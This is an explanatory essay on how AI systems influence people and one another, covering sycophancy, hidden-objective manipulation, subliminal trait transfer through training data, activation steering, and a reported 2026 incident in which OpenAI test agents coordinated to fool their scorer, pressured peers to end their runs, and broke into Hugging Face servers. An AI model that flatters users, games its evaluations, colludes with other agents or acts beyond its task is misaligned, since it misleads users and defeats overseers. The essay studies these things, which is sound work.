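An assistant that searches on someone's behalf can influence her more simply, by choosing which options she sees. If a catalogue contains 100 kettles and the assistant shows her four, it has ruled out 96 before saying anything about the four. She may compare them carefully and feel, correctly, that nobody pushed her towards any one of them. But if all four come from the same company, that company will get the sale unless she looks elsewhere.

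Researchers at Princeton tested what happens when an assistant has a hidden commercial interest. About 2,000 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. On the search page, where the sponsored books only got better positions, about 22 per cent of people chose one. When the chatbot promoted them, about 61 per cent did, and most people didn't notice the steering.

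Since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, a shopper whom nothing influenced would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time. That makes it possible to estimate how many people the chatbot swayed. Suppose a share *f* of shoppers take whatever it promotes, and the rest pick a sponsored book only by chance:

0.61 = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.20

This gives *f* = 0.41 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.51. On this simple model, the chatbot determined the choice of about half its customers, while a good position on the search page did so for two or three in a hundred. But the chatbot both selected and described the books, so the figure combines the effects of selection and a good sales pitch. It also concerns free choices among books, where one random sponsored novel may be about as enjoyable as another. People might resist more if they were choosing a pension.

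Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied choices where the hidden aim worked against the user, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents, which discussed financial or emotional decisions with them. A neutral agent tried to help, another had a secret objective, and the last had the secret objective plus a set of explicit psychological tactics. The researchers recorded how many participants shifted towards options that would harm them:

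| Decision | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

More than a third of people moved towards a bad financial option even with the neutral agent, which was trying to help. Subtracting the neutral column leaves an effect of 26.5 points for financial decisions and 29.5 for emotional ones. Giving the agent explicit tactics added nothing to this effect, probably because the model had already learned such tactics from its training text. So a company would gain little by forbidding its chatbot to use a list of known tricks if it left the objective in place.

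Unlike the analysts' agent, these two agents had an aim that went against the user's interests, and they concealed it. This is manipulation on nearly any philosophical account. But the participants were considering scenarios, not their own savings, and 233 people divided among three agents are too few to detect small differences between the two manipulative ones.

### Why assistants agree with people

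Somebody had to give the shopping chatbot a hidden aim. An assistant can also mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can come from the stage of training that pushes models towards answers people rate highly.

Raters often compare two answers and say which they prefer. Someone who asks whether her business plan is good can tell at once whether an answer agrees with her, but she may need two years to find out whether it was right. So her rating will reflect agreement more reliably than accuracy, even if she wants the truth.

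A slight preference of this sort can produce a strong habit. In an idealised version of the training,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (wins ÷ losses)^*k*

where "wins" and "losses" count how often raters prefer the agreeable answer to the candid one, and *k* is larger the harder the developer pushes the model towards preferred answers. Suppose the model starts out agreeing half the time, so the odds are 1, and raters prefer agreement in 55 comparisons out of 100. With *k* = 10, the odds become (55 ÷ 45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 88 per cent of the time. Neither the raters nor the developer wanted a flatterer. Real training is messier than this, and developers can measure sycophancy and train against it.

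Sycophancy can also increase as an assistant gathers information about a user. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and compared how five models answered with and without this context. The models often agreed with users more when they had the context. Condensed user profiles, like those that assistants store as "memory", produced the largest increases in three of the five models. One model showed no significant change.

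The Scholarly Kitchen also describes a less explicit form of agreement, "perspective mirroring", in which a system adopts the user's perspective and plays down inconvenient evidence. A researcher with a favourite theory might get a literature summary that calls the studies against it "preliminary" and the studies for it "suggestive". Each description could be defensible, so she would have no particular sentence to object to.

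An AI's agreement also changes how people behave outside the conversation. In studies of advice about personal conflicts, sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, and made them like the assistant more. These users have no reason to complain, and the other person in the conflict isn't part of the conversation.

### A million and a half conversations

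Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary life. Anthropic tried to find out from about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In the study, "disempowerment" covers three outcomes: reality distortion, where a person's beliefs become less accurate; value judgement distortion, where their value judgements shift away from those they really hold; and action distortion, where their actions stop matching their values.

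Anthropic could see only the conversations, not what happened to the people afterwards, so it measured the potential for each outcome. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, set aside purely technical exchanges and rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, if someone with common symptoms feared a rare disease, the rating for reality distortion was "none" if Claude pointed out that many conditions share those symptoms, and "severe" if it confirmed the person's self-diagnosis without any caveat. The researchers checked the ratings against human judgements.

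About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and one in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential for each type appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and close to zero in those about software development.

At a rate of one in 1,300, a service that handled ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 such conversations daily. But rates this low are hard to measure. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 60 per cent of a measured rate of one in 6,000. The order of magnitude is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figure, particularly for action distortion.

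In the severe cases of reality distortion, users presented speculative theories and Claude endorsed them with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Some users then built more and more elaborate stories on these theories. In cases of action distortion, Claude usually wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user sent it. Some of these users came back and expressed regret. One wrote, "It wasn't me," and others said they should have listened to their intuition.

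The study found that users took an active part. They asked Claude what to do or had it write their messages, and mostly accepted the answer without objecting. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily ceding their judgement while Claude obliged. That conclusion is convenient for the company that makes Claude. Ratings for disempowerment also rose with signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so the users who ceded the most were often the least able to look after themselves. Still, Anthropic's description fits the examples better than the idea that Claude pursued an aim of its own. But flattering a person in crisis may exploit a weakness even without such an aim.

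Users' ratings were a poor guide to the danger. Among conversations rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on distorted values or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Unlike people who regret a message they sent, they don't know that anything went wrong. Training on such ratings would slowly reduce the errors that users come to regret, but it would reward conversations that leave people with false beliefs.

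The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, so troubling ones would be overrepresented. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of models to the next, so if the rise is real, it is probably due at least partly to how people use the assistant.

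### Attachment

Attachment can also give an assistant influence over people. Strong signs of attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, appeared in about one in 1,200 conversations in Anthropic's data, and conversations with stronger signs also had more potential for disempowerment. This correlation does not show that attachment was the cause, because lonely or unhappy people may be more likely both to become attached and to accept bad advice.

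The UK AI Security Institute has studied the question by following people over time. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) includes relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception among the capabilities that make up an AI system's influence. A relationship-seeking system behaves as though it wants a personal bond with the user. The institute found a pattern like addiction, in which people sought more of the AI's company while enjoying it less.

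The moderately relationship-seeking systems created the strongest attachment. Perhaps people find it embarrassing when an assistant declares its devotion early on, but think it is just being nice when it remembers their dog's name. If so, a developer who removed only the most blatant behaviour would leave the more effective kind in place.

The gap between wanting and enjoying also makes it hard to measure harm by asking users or counting visits. Visits would go up, and a company might reasonably conclude that people liked the product. For this sort of reason, Gausen criticises training that optimises for people's short-term preferences.

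None of this shows that attached users adopt an assistant's opinions. But someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for a year will probably give its advice more weight than a stranger's, and may be as reluctant to check it as they would be to check up on a friend.

### Influence that nobody planned

In the analyst experiment, researchers gave the agent its preferences. They also ran it without any such instructions, and KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary agent therefore has preferences about how to evaluate a farm advisory service, although probably no one at Anthropic considered the matter. These preferences probably come from methods that were common in the training text or that pleased the people who rated answers.

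The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that such preferences, which may be arbitrary and which nobody chose, could shape important policies and research. A default like this is harder to discover than a bribe or a hidden instruction, because there is no instruction to find and nobody gains from it. It is also harder to discover than the slant in the experiment. There, a coin flip decided whether an analyst's agent favoured crop per hectare or crop per unit of cost, and the difference between the two groups exposed the influence. If every agent has the same preference, the analysts will all tend to make the same choice, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

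## How one AI system can influence another

AI systems increasingly write for other AI systems as well as for people. For example, one agent may search the web, another may summarise the results, and a third may decide what to buy. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that language models also write training text for other models, filter the documents those models learn from and judge their answers. One AI system can influence another by sending it a message, shaping what it learns or, with enough access, editing its internal state while it runs. Sending a message works much like ordinary persuasion, but people have no real equivalent of editing another's internal state.

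### Why messages are hard to keep out

A model has no firm boundary between its instructions and its source material because it receives both as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the developer more authority than a web page, but nothing in the computation enforces this learned tendency. A well-written database program, by contrast, can ensure that whatever a customer types as a name is never treated as a command.

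Ignoring every request in outside text wouldn't solve the problem. If a colleague's email says that a meeting has moved to Thursday and asks everyone to update their calendars, an assistant that ignores the request isn't much use. The assistant has to judge who is asking and whether its user would want it to comply, and it makes that judgement with the same processing it uses to read the email.

Agents take in such text throughout a task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) list emails, calendars, chat channels, web pages and the output of the agent's own tools as sources. Another AI system that can write to any of these can try to influence the agent with arguments as well as orders.

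### Arguments between models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven language models try to talk one another out of their answers. When a model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, they showed it another model's argument for a particular wrong answer and counted how often it switched to that answer. On matters of opinion, the other model argued for a stance that the first hadn't taken.

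Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues tested what happened when they added this reasoning to the persuader's message, and what happened when they added something else:

| Added to the persuader's message | Listeners who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
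| Random fragments of words | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The reasoning raised the rate by 19.5 points, but filler raised it by 16, so most of the gain seems to come from length. The experiments on people left open whether long lists of claims persuade through their content or merely look impressive. The answer is much clearer for these models, because filler has no content. Padding a message with filler exploits a weakness in the listener instead of giving it another reason, so it is manipulation under the definition used here. Content still matters somewhat, since adding another model's reasoning, which may have contradicted the message, worked less well than adding nothing.

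Weaker models changed their answers more easily, but stronger models were not much better at persuading. This is evidence against the idea that persuasive skill grows with general ability, at least on simple questions. Models that reasoned before replying were harder to persuade, by 3.4 points on average when the persuader did not show its reasoning and by 10.4 points when it did. Telling the listener to look for unsupported claims also made it harder to persuade, though Zhao and colleagues warn that this can stop a model from accepting a good correction.

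The exact rates are less reliable than the comparisons, because models may favour options in some positions over others, and the correct answer was always option A while the persuader always argued for option D. When the researchers swapped the two, the pattern held but the rates changed. The experiment also measured answers only within a single exchange. A message doesn't change the listening model's weights, so the model would start afresh in a new conversation unless the text was carried over, for example in a stored memory.

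Models also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. Jeong and colleagues asked three small models for their opinions on contested questions, showed them an argument or some control text, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano changed its stance 51.5 per cent of the time without a persuasive tactic, and an appeal to authority raised this to 69.4 per cent. Meta's Llama changed its stance 86.7 per cent of the time without a tactic, and every tactic lowered the figure. Without a comparison group, urgent appeals would have seemed to persuade Llama two times in three, when they made it less likely to change.

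### Chains and networks

Messages between agents often pass through other agents. Zhao and colleagues tested chains in which model A had to persuade B, and B then had to persuade C. In one chain, A persuaded C 54.2 per cent of the time directly but only 19.6 per cent of the time through B. Some loss is expected, because two independent steps that each worked 54 per cent of the time would both work only about 29 per cent of the time (0.54² = 0.29). The rest may have occurred because B, a weaker model, couldn't rebuild the argument it had accepted.

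In another chain, on matters of opinion, the indirect route did slightly better than the direct one, at 65.5 against 63.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that B restated the argument in a style that suited C. The 1.6-point difference may be chance, but the indirect route did no worse than the direct one.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies larger groups. It reports 4,400 simulations with four models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from real Twitter networks. In each simulation, one agent had to promote the policy, and in half of them another had to oppose it. The rest could post, comment, repost or do nothing for ten rounds.

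After each round, the simulation asked every other agent how far it agreed with the statement, with seven options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It used the probabilities that the model gave to the options, instead of only its top choice:

stance = [0 × *p*₁ + 1 × *p*₂ + ... + 6 × *p*₇] ÷ 6

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first option, and so on. A score of 0 means certain disagreement and 1 means certain agreement. An agent that split its probability equally between "neutral" (3) and the next option up (4) would score 3.5 ÷ 6, or 0.58.

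With a lone persuader, 69 to 83 per cent of agents in the four sparser networks, depending on the model, shifted their stance towards the persuader's by at least a tenth of the scale. In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent did. When an opponent also posted, average stances ended close to the model's default stance without any discussion. This is some evidence that rival advisers cancel each other out, but the default stance may itself be wrong, and many agents swung back and forth along the way.

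In the two-sided simulations, agents that saw more posts from a persuader moved further towards its position. Over a whole run, posts seen directly from the opponent were associated with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 against the policy. Posts that other agents had passed on were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. So agents that were not told to persuade anyone still had some influence, though far less than the persuaders.

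These are correlations, because the agents weren't randomly assigned to see more or fewer posts. In the one-sided simulations, seeing more posts made no consistent difference, which is odd if the posts moved the agents. The simulation also writes each agent's measured stance back into the agent's description of itself, which may help small shifts build up. Every simulation in the main set had at least one persuader, so there is no comparison group of agents that talked only among themselves.

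Agents hardly ever announced that they had changed position, which is the most useful finding for an investigator. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages reversed an earlier position, and about 12 per cent softened one. Someone who read only the messages would have missed most of the changes that the repeated questions revealed.

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It simulated elections with two candidates and 16 voters on an imitation of Twitter, then used another model to label the persuasion techniques in their messages. That model found 125,254 uses of these techniques in about 43,000 posts and comments, nearly three per message. This shows that the models argue in familiar ways, such as by appealing to credibility, but not that their arguments changed any votes. The study also ran only 11 elections, too few to tell which model campaigned best. In one strange episode, the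 agents became preoccupied with "ink" and collectively demanded written proof, although nobody had programmed them to.

### Changed opinions and changed work

What an agent says about a policy matters little if it then does its job exactly as before. To test whether persuasion carries over, Jeong and colleagues gave agents an argument about a political topic and asked them to commit to its conclusion. The agents then had to write code or research something unrelated, such as how to stop smoking. Other agents had a neutral conversation of the same form first, or none at all. The averages were:

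| Earlier conversation | Research time | Websites visited | Coding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 2.47 | 21 seconds |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 2.08 | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 2.42 | 25 seconds |

Agents spent 56 per cent longer on research and covered 16.3 per cent more websites after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one. Compared with no conversation, however, they spent only 15 per cent longer and covered about the same number of websites. Jeong and colleagues conclude that persuasion affected the later work, but the neutral conversation stands out in all three columns. Agents that had resisted the argument also behaved much like those that had accepted it, which is hard to explain if a change of opinion caused the difference.

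The experiment is therefore good evidence that irrelevant earlier text can change how an agent works, but little evidence that being persuaded does. A follow-up with 250 runs per version supports this. Just before the research task, the researchers added text to the context saying that the agent believed or disbelieved a claim about an unrelated policy. Agents described as believing the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those described as disbelieving it and 4.3 for a neutral version. A reader of the finished report would have no reason to suspect that a sentence about an unrelated policy had cut the number of searches by about a quarter.

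### Agents that bargain

Prices are a better record of influence than opinions, because somebody pays them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

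Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus versions with real goods. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Users represented by the stronger agent, Opus, completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, differences of 13 and 12 per cent on an average price of about $20. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Some of the advantage may have come from finding better opportunities, since agents chose whom to deal with. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively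 made no detectable difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. That split is consistent with no preference, but the group is too small to rule one out. It also isn't obvious that they should have minded, since the bundles contained different things and a person who got the book she wanted may not care about two dollars. But someone judging a single deal can't see the price that a better agent would have got.

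The market mainly shows that one agent can gain at another's expense in ordinary bargaining, and that the person whose agent did worse may be content with the result. Nothing in the exchanges Anthropic published suggests that Opus won by deceit. One agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, begged for a bicycle that would "turn everything around" for him. Another excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Neither statement was true, but there is no sign that either affected the price.

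### A supervisor with the same blind spots

An obvious safeguard is to have one AI system supervise another. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic tried this in a small shop in its office. An agent called Claudius had been running the shop at a loss, partly because employees kept talking it into discounts. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, another agent based on the same model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

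After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The shop began to make money, although Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash's involvement.

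Cash may have approved eight requests in nine out of obedience or because some of them were sensible, so the figure alone can't show who was influencing whom. To find out how much Cash relied on Claudius, someone would have had to change Claudius's recommendation for the same customer and see whether Cash's decision changed too.

The two agents also led each other astray when no customer was involved. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had been chatting all night and had drifted from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". Nobody had given either agent that aim, and each apparently responded to the other's enthusiasm with slightly more. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, neither agent objected, and a human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

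Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their shared model. These blind spots make a second check much less useful. Suppose Claudius proposes 100 bad deals and a supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If 60 of the 100 instead come from a blind spot that the supervisor shares, it misses all 60 and catches 80 per cent of the other 40, so 68 get through. Such correlated errors can make two agreeing agents look more reliable than they are.

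Anthropic didn't try a supervisor based on a different model, so we can't tell from the shop how much that would have helped. Stricter instructions later stopped much of the rambling and some of the unwise discounts. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it replied also worked well, perhaps because a checklist doesn't depend on a second agent's judgement.

### Traits hidden in training data

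Training can have a more lasting effect than a message because it changes the model's weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass on a preference to another through training data that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers throw away any answer that contains something other than numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal and to mention owls in stories.

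The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as copies of the same base model. A plausible explanation is that a model uses many of the same weights for numbers as for animals. When the teacher's tendency to favour owls slightly changes the numbers it produces, training the student to produce those numbers adjusts the shared weights in much the same direction, which also shifts the student's answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under suitable conditions, imitating a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. In an unrelated model, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

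Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect between independently created models, but later experiments have found a weaker version. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models for which the developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training text separately. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every comparison student, and by how much:

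| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every comparison | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column leaves out the failures, which makes the results in the lower rows look stronger than they are. Even so, such results would be very unlikely if students of an unrelated teacher never picked anything up from it. Feng and colleagues found the same gap in larger models. They trained two students on a million number lists from a cat-loving version of Alibaba's Qwen. The student based on Qwen named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the one based on Llama did so in a few per cent.

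The way developers train the student also affects whether it picks up a hidden preference. One common method, which needs less computing power, adjusts only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. Feng and colleagues found that this method can make a hidden preference more likely to pass to the student, even though it normally limits how much a model changes. When trained on about 26,000 number lists, the most restricted student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all free to change. The researchers hypothesise that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that "prefer cats" is a simpler change than memorising thousands of numbers.

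Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argued that the effect needs a particular class of training algorithm, but both Feng and Tang and colleagues got it without one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher had. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Some of the signal may therefore lie in how often the teacher uses each number.

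Students can acquire more than a harmless taste for owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that they often move towards both the teacher's trait and related traits. Feng and colleagues, repeating an earlier experiment, used a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Some students picked up this rule from the teacher's predictions on number lists. A tester whose questions never included a woman's name would not have detected it.

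Checking the data for suspicious content helps only when the data contains hints that can be detected, and a list of numbers gives a human reader none. In a related experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and another model removed the answers that hinted at it. Feng and colleagues later found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers, and a different checking model rejected about half of a sample of these. Student models trained on data filtered by the new checker showed the preference much less often. Such hints may explain why a preference can pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose.

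### Editing a model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, without sending it a message or training it. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. To find the pattern that goes with loving cats, Blank and colleagues recorded a model's activations with the instruction "You love cats" and with a neutral instruction, and subtracted:

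*v* = average activations with the cat instruction − average activations with the neutral one

This list of differences, *v*, is called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations in a later conversation,

new activations = old activations + *s* × *v*

makes the model behave somewhat as if it had read the instruction. The number *s* sets the strength.

Blank and colleagues think this also explains subliminal learning. They found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations nearly in the direction of *v*. When they undid that shift, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared. When they removed *v* from the teacher before it wrote its numbers, students developed almost no preference for cats.

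Steering failed to make one model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. Feng and colleagues later used a different training method and got preferences for rabbits and frogs to transfer strongly, though a preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that a model is immune.

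In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether language models notice changes to their internal activations. He added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then asked whether it detected an inserted thought and what the thought was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. The model can therefore detect some of these edits, but it misses too many to rely on this ability.

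In another of his experiments, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was a mistake. When he also inserted the word's concept into the model's activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. The analysts who called the agent's recommendation their own made a similar mistake. An edited model's account of its motives is therefore poor evidence that those motives are its own.

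### Where influence becomes control

An influencer controls a listener only if it can move the listener towards whichever answer it chooses, and the measure used for human advisers can test this for models too. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 65.8 per cent of listeners switched to the persuader's answer when the message included its reasoning. If almost none would have chosen that answer after an argument for the one they already had, the measure is about 0.66. That is strong influence, close to the 0.72 for human analysts, but about a third of the listeners didn't switch. The rates also varied widely, with weak models switching much more often than those that reasoned first.

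Bargaining and supervision fall further short. In bargaining, Opus moved prices by about an eighth but could not dictate them. In supervision, Claudius and Cash influenced each other, but neither consistently got its way, and their worst conversations served no goal anyone had given them.

Training data can come much closer. The student that named the cat 87 per cent of the time would presumably have named the owl as readily if its teacher had loved owls, since that preference also transfers well. That would put the measure above 0.8. The influence also bypasses the student's reasoning, because number lists contain no argument for it to assess. "Mind control" is therefore a fairly literal description, but only for preferences that transfer. A teacher that loved leopards would have had little influence, and so would one whose student came from an unrelated model.

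Editing activations is the most literal case of influence, because it changes the computation that produces the model's answers. Steering is control when it works in every direction the editor wants. The failures with raccoons and giraffes show that even direct access to the activations doesn't guarantee control, at least with a method as simple as adding one list of numbers.

The methods that come closest to control also require the most access. To edit another model's activations, an AI system would have to gain access to the computer running that model. To influence a related model through training data, it would need somebody to train that model on its writing, which developers already do routinely and for good reasons. An agent with neither kind of access has to rely on messages, as AI agents did when they recruited other agents in July 2026.

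## AI agents that recruited other agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents a task each and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Without any human telling them to, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week on a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers with leaked passwords and newly discovered software flaws.

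Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days and could remove confidential details from their report, but it didn't pay them.

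In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a model to persuade somebody. In July 2026, agents tried to get other agents to give up their own tasks, though nobody had asked them to, and some of the others agreed. The messages may have persuaded or pressured those agents, or they may have been inclined to do it anyway.

### Why the agents wanted volunteers

Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But some had read a paper about the test and came to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had seen its flag this way. They called such an agent "poisoned".

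They were wrong about this. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

Because of this mistake, agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some of their experiments could make an agent fail its own task. To find out how the scorer worked, an agent had to submit an answer, which ended its run, and leave behind a program that would report to the others. In another experiment, an agent had to shut down the program it was trying to break into, with no way to restore it if the idea failed. The agents called this "sacrifice", and one message asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", which meant losing its chance of passing a test.

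### The coordinator and its recruiters

The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived. The first agent shared its notes with the newcomer because the newcomer had a much larger budget and could work for much longer before its run ended. Wijk and colleagues call the newcomer PHASEONE[big], where the bracketed word replaces a part of its name that OpenAI removed.

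PHASEONE[big] soon began to coordinate efforts to fool the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. These percentages are uncertain because the investigators counted its assignments and the board's total in different ways.

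Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so PHASEONE[big] also reached agents it never wrote to. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 per cent. The figure doesn't show how many carried out the assignment, or how many would have done the same work without it.

PHASEONE[big] turned some long-running agents into recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and tried to convince them to run the risky experiments. On 10 July, several recruits tried to get information out of the scorer, apparently without success. Early the next day, recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and a dozen or more other agents seem to have sent it suggestions and code. Another agent wrongly warned it that many of their machines were about to reset, so it hurried.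 The experiment partly worked. After URI23816B submitted its answer, the board received the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

The recruiters chose agents that were nearly finished, which made sense because those agents had less to lose. But those agents were also the most likely to agree, so the recruiters may have been less persuasive than they seem.

The agents also developed rules for working together, such as posting HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a plan, but they didn't always follow these rules. One agent said it would go ahead with a risky proposal unless somebody vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds.

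### The agent with a large budget

An agent called EARLY[big] was an unusual recruit because it still had a very large budget. The other agents wanted it to end its run early for an ambitious experiment on the scorer. It understood the rules to mean that it was already poisoned, but still doubted that ending its run was a good trade. It wrote in its reasoning, "[S]acrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" The "oracle" was the information the experiment would provide.

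Other agents told it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues quote part of the agents' reply: "GO ... SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". EARLY[big] eventually agreed and recorded its reason: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this episode late in their work and couldn't determine how the experiment went.

The quoted reply gives EARLY[big] an order but no reason to follow it. EARLY[big] recorded that it yielded because it had little to lose, but it already knew the basis for that reason when it hesitated. This suggests that the pressure led it to yield. But laboratory tests have found that language models also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them, so EARLY[big] might have persuaded itself.

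### The agent that tried to delay

KAM1196A had promised to shut down the program it was trying to break into. Its reasoning at the time was "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours.

An agent called ARVO36861B, which may have been the agent 36861 that the coordinator had appointed as a recruiter, pressed KAM1196A to keep its word. It wrote "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds", and then asked KAM1196A to "honor" its commitment. In other words, keeping the commitment would not lower KAM1196A's score and would help hundreds of agents.

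KAM1196A addressed all three points in its reasoning. It noted that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget. But it also wrote that "continuity and fairness says go", that the information was very valuable to many others, and that its own mistake with the flag had lowered the value of its run. It concluded, "We'll honor." The investigators pieced the message together from two parts and aren't certain that the parts belong together. They also couldn't confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

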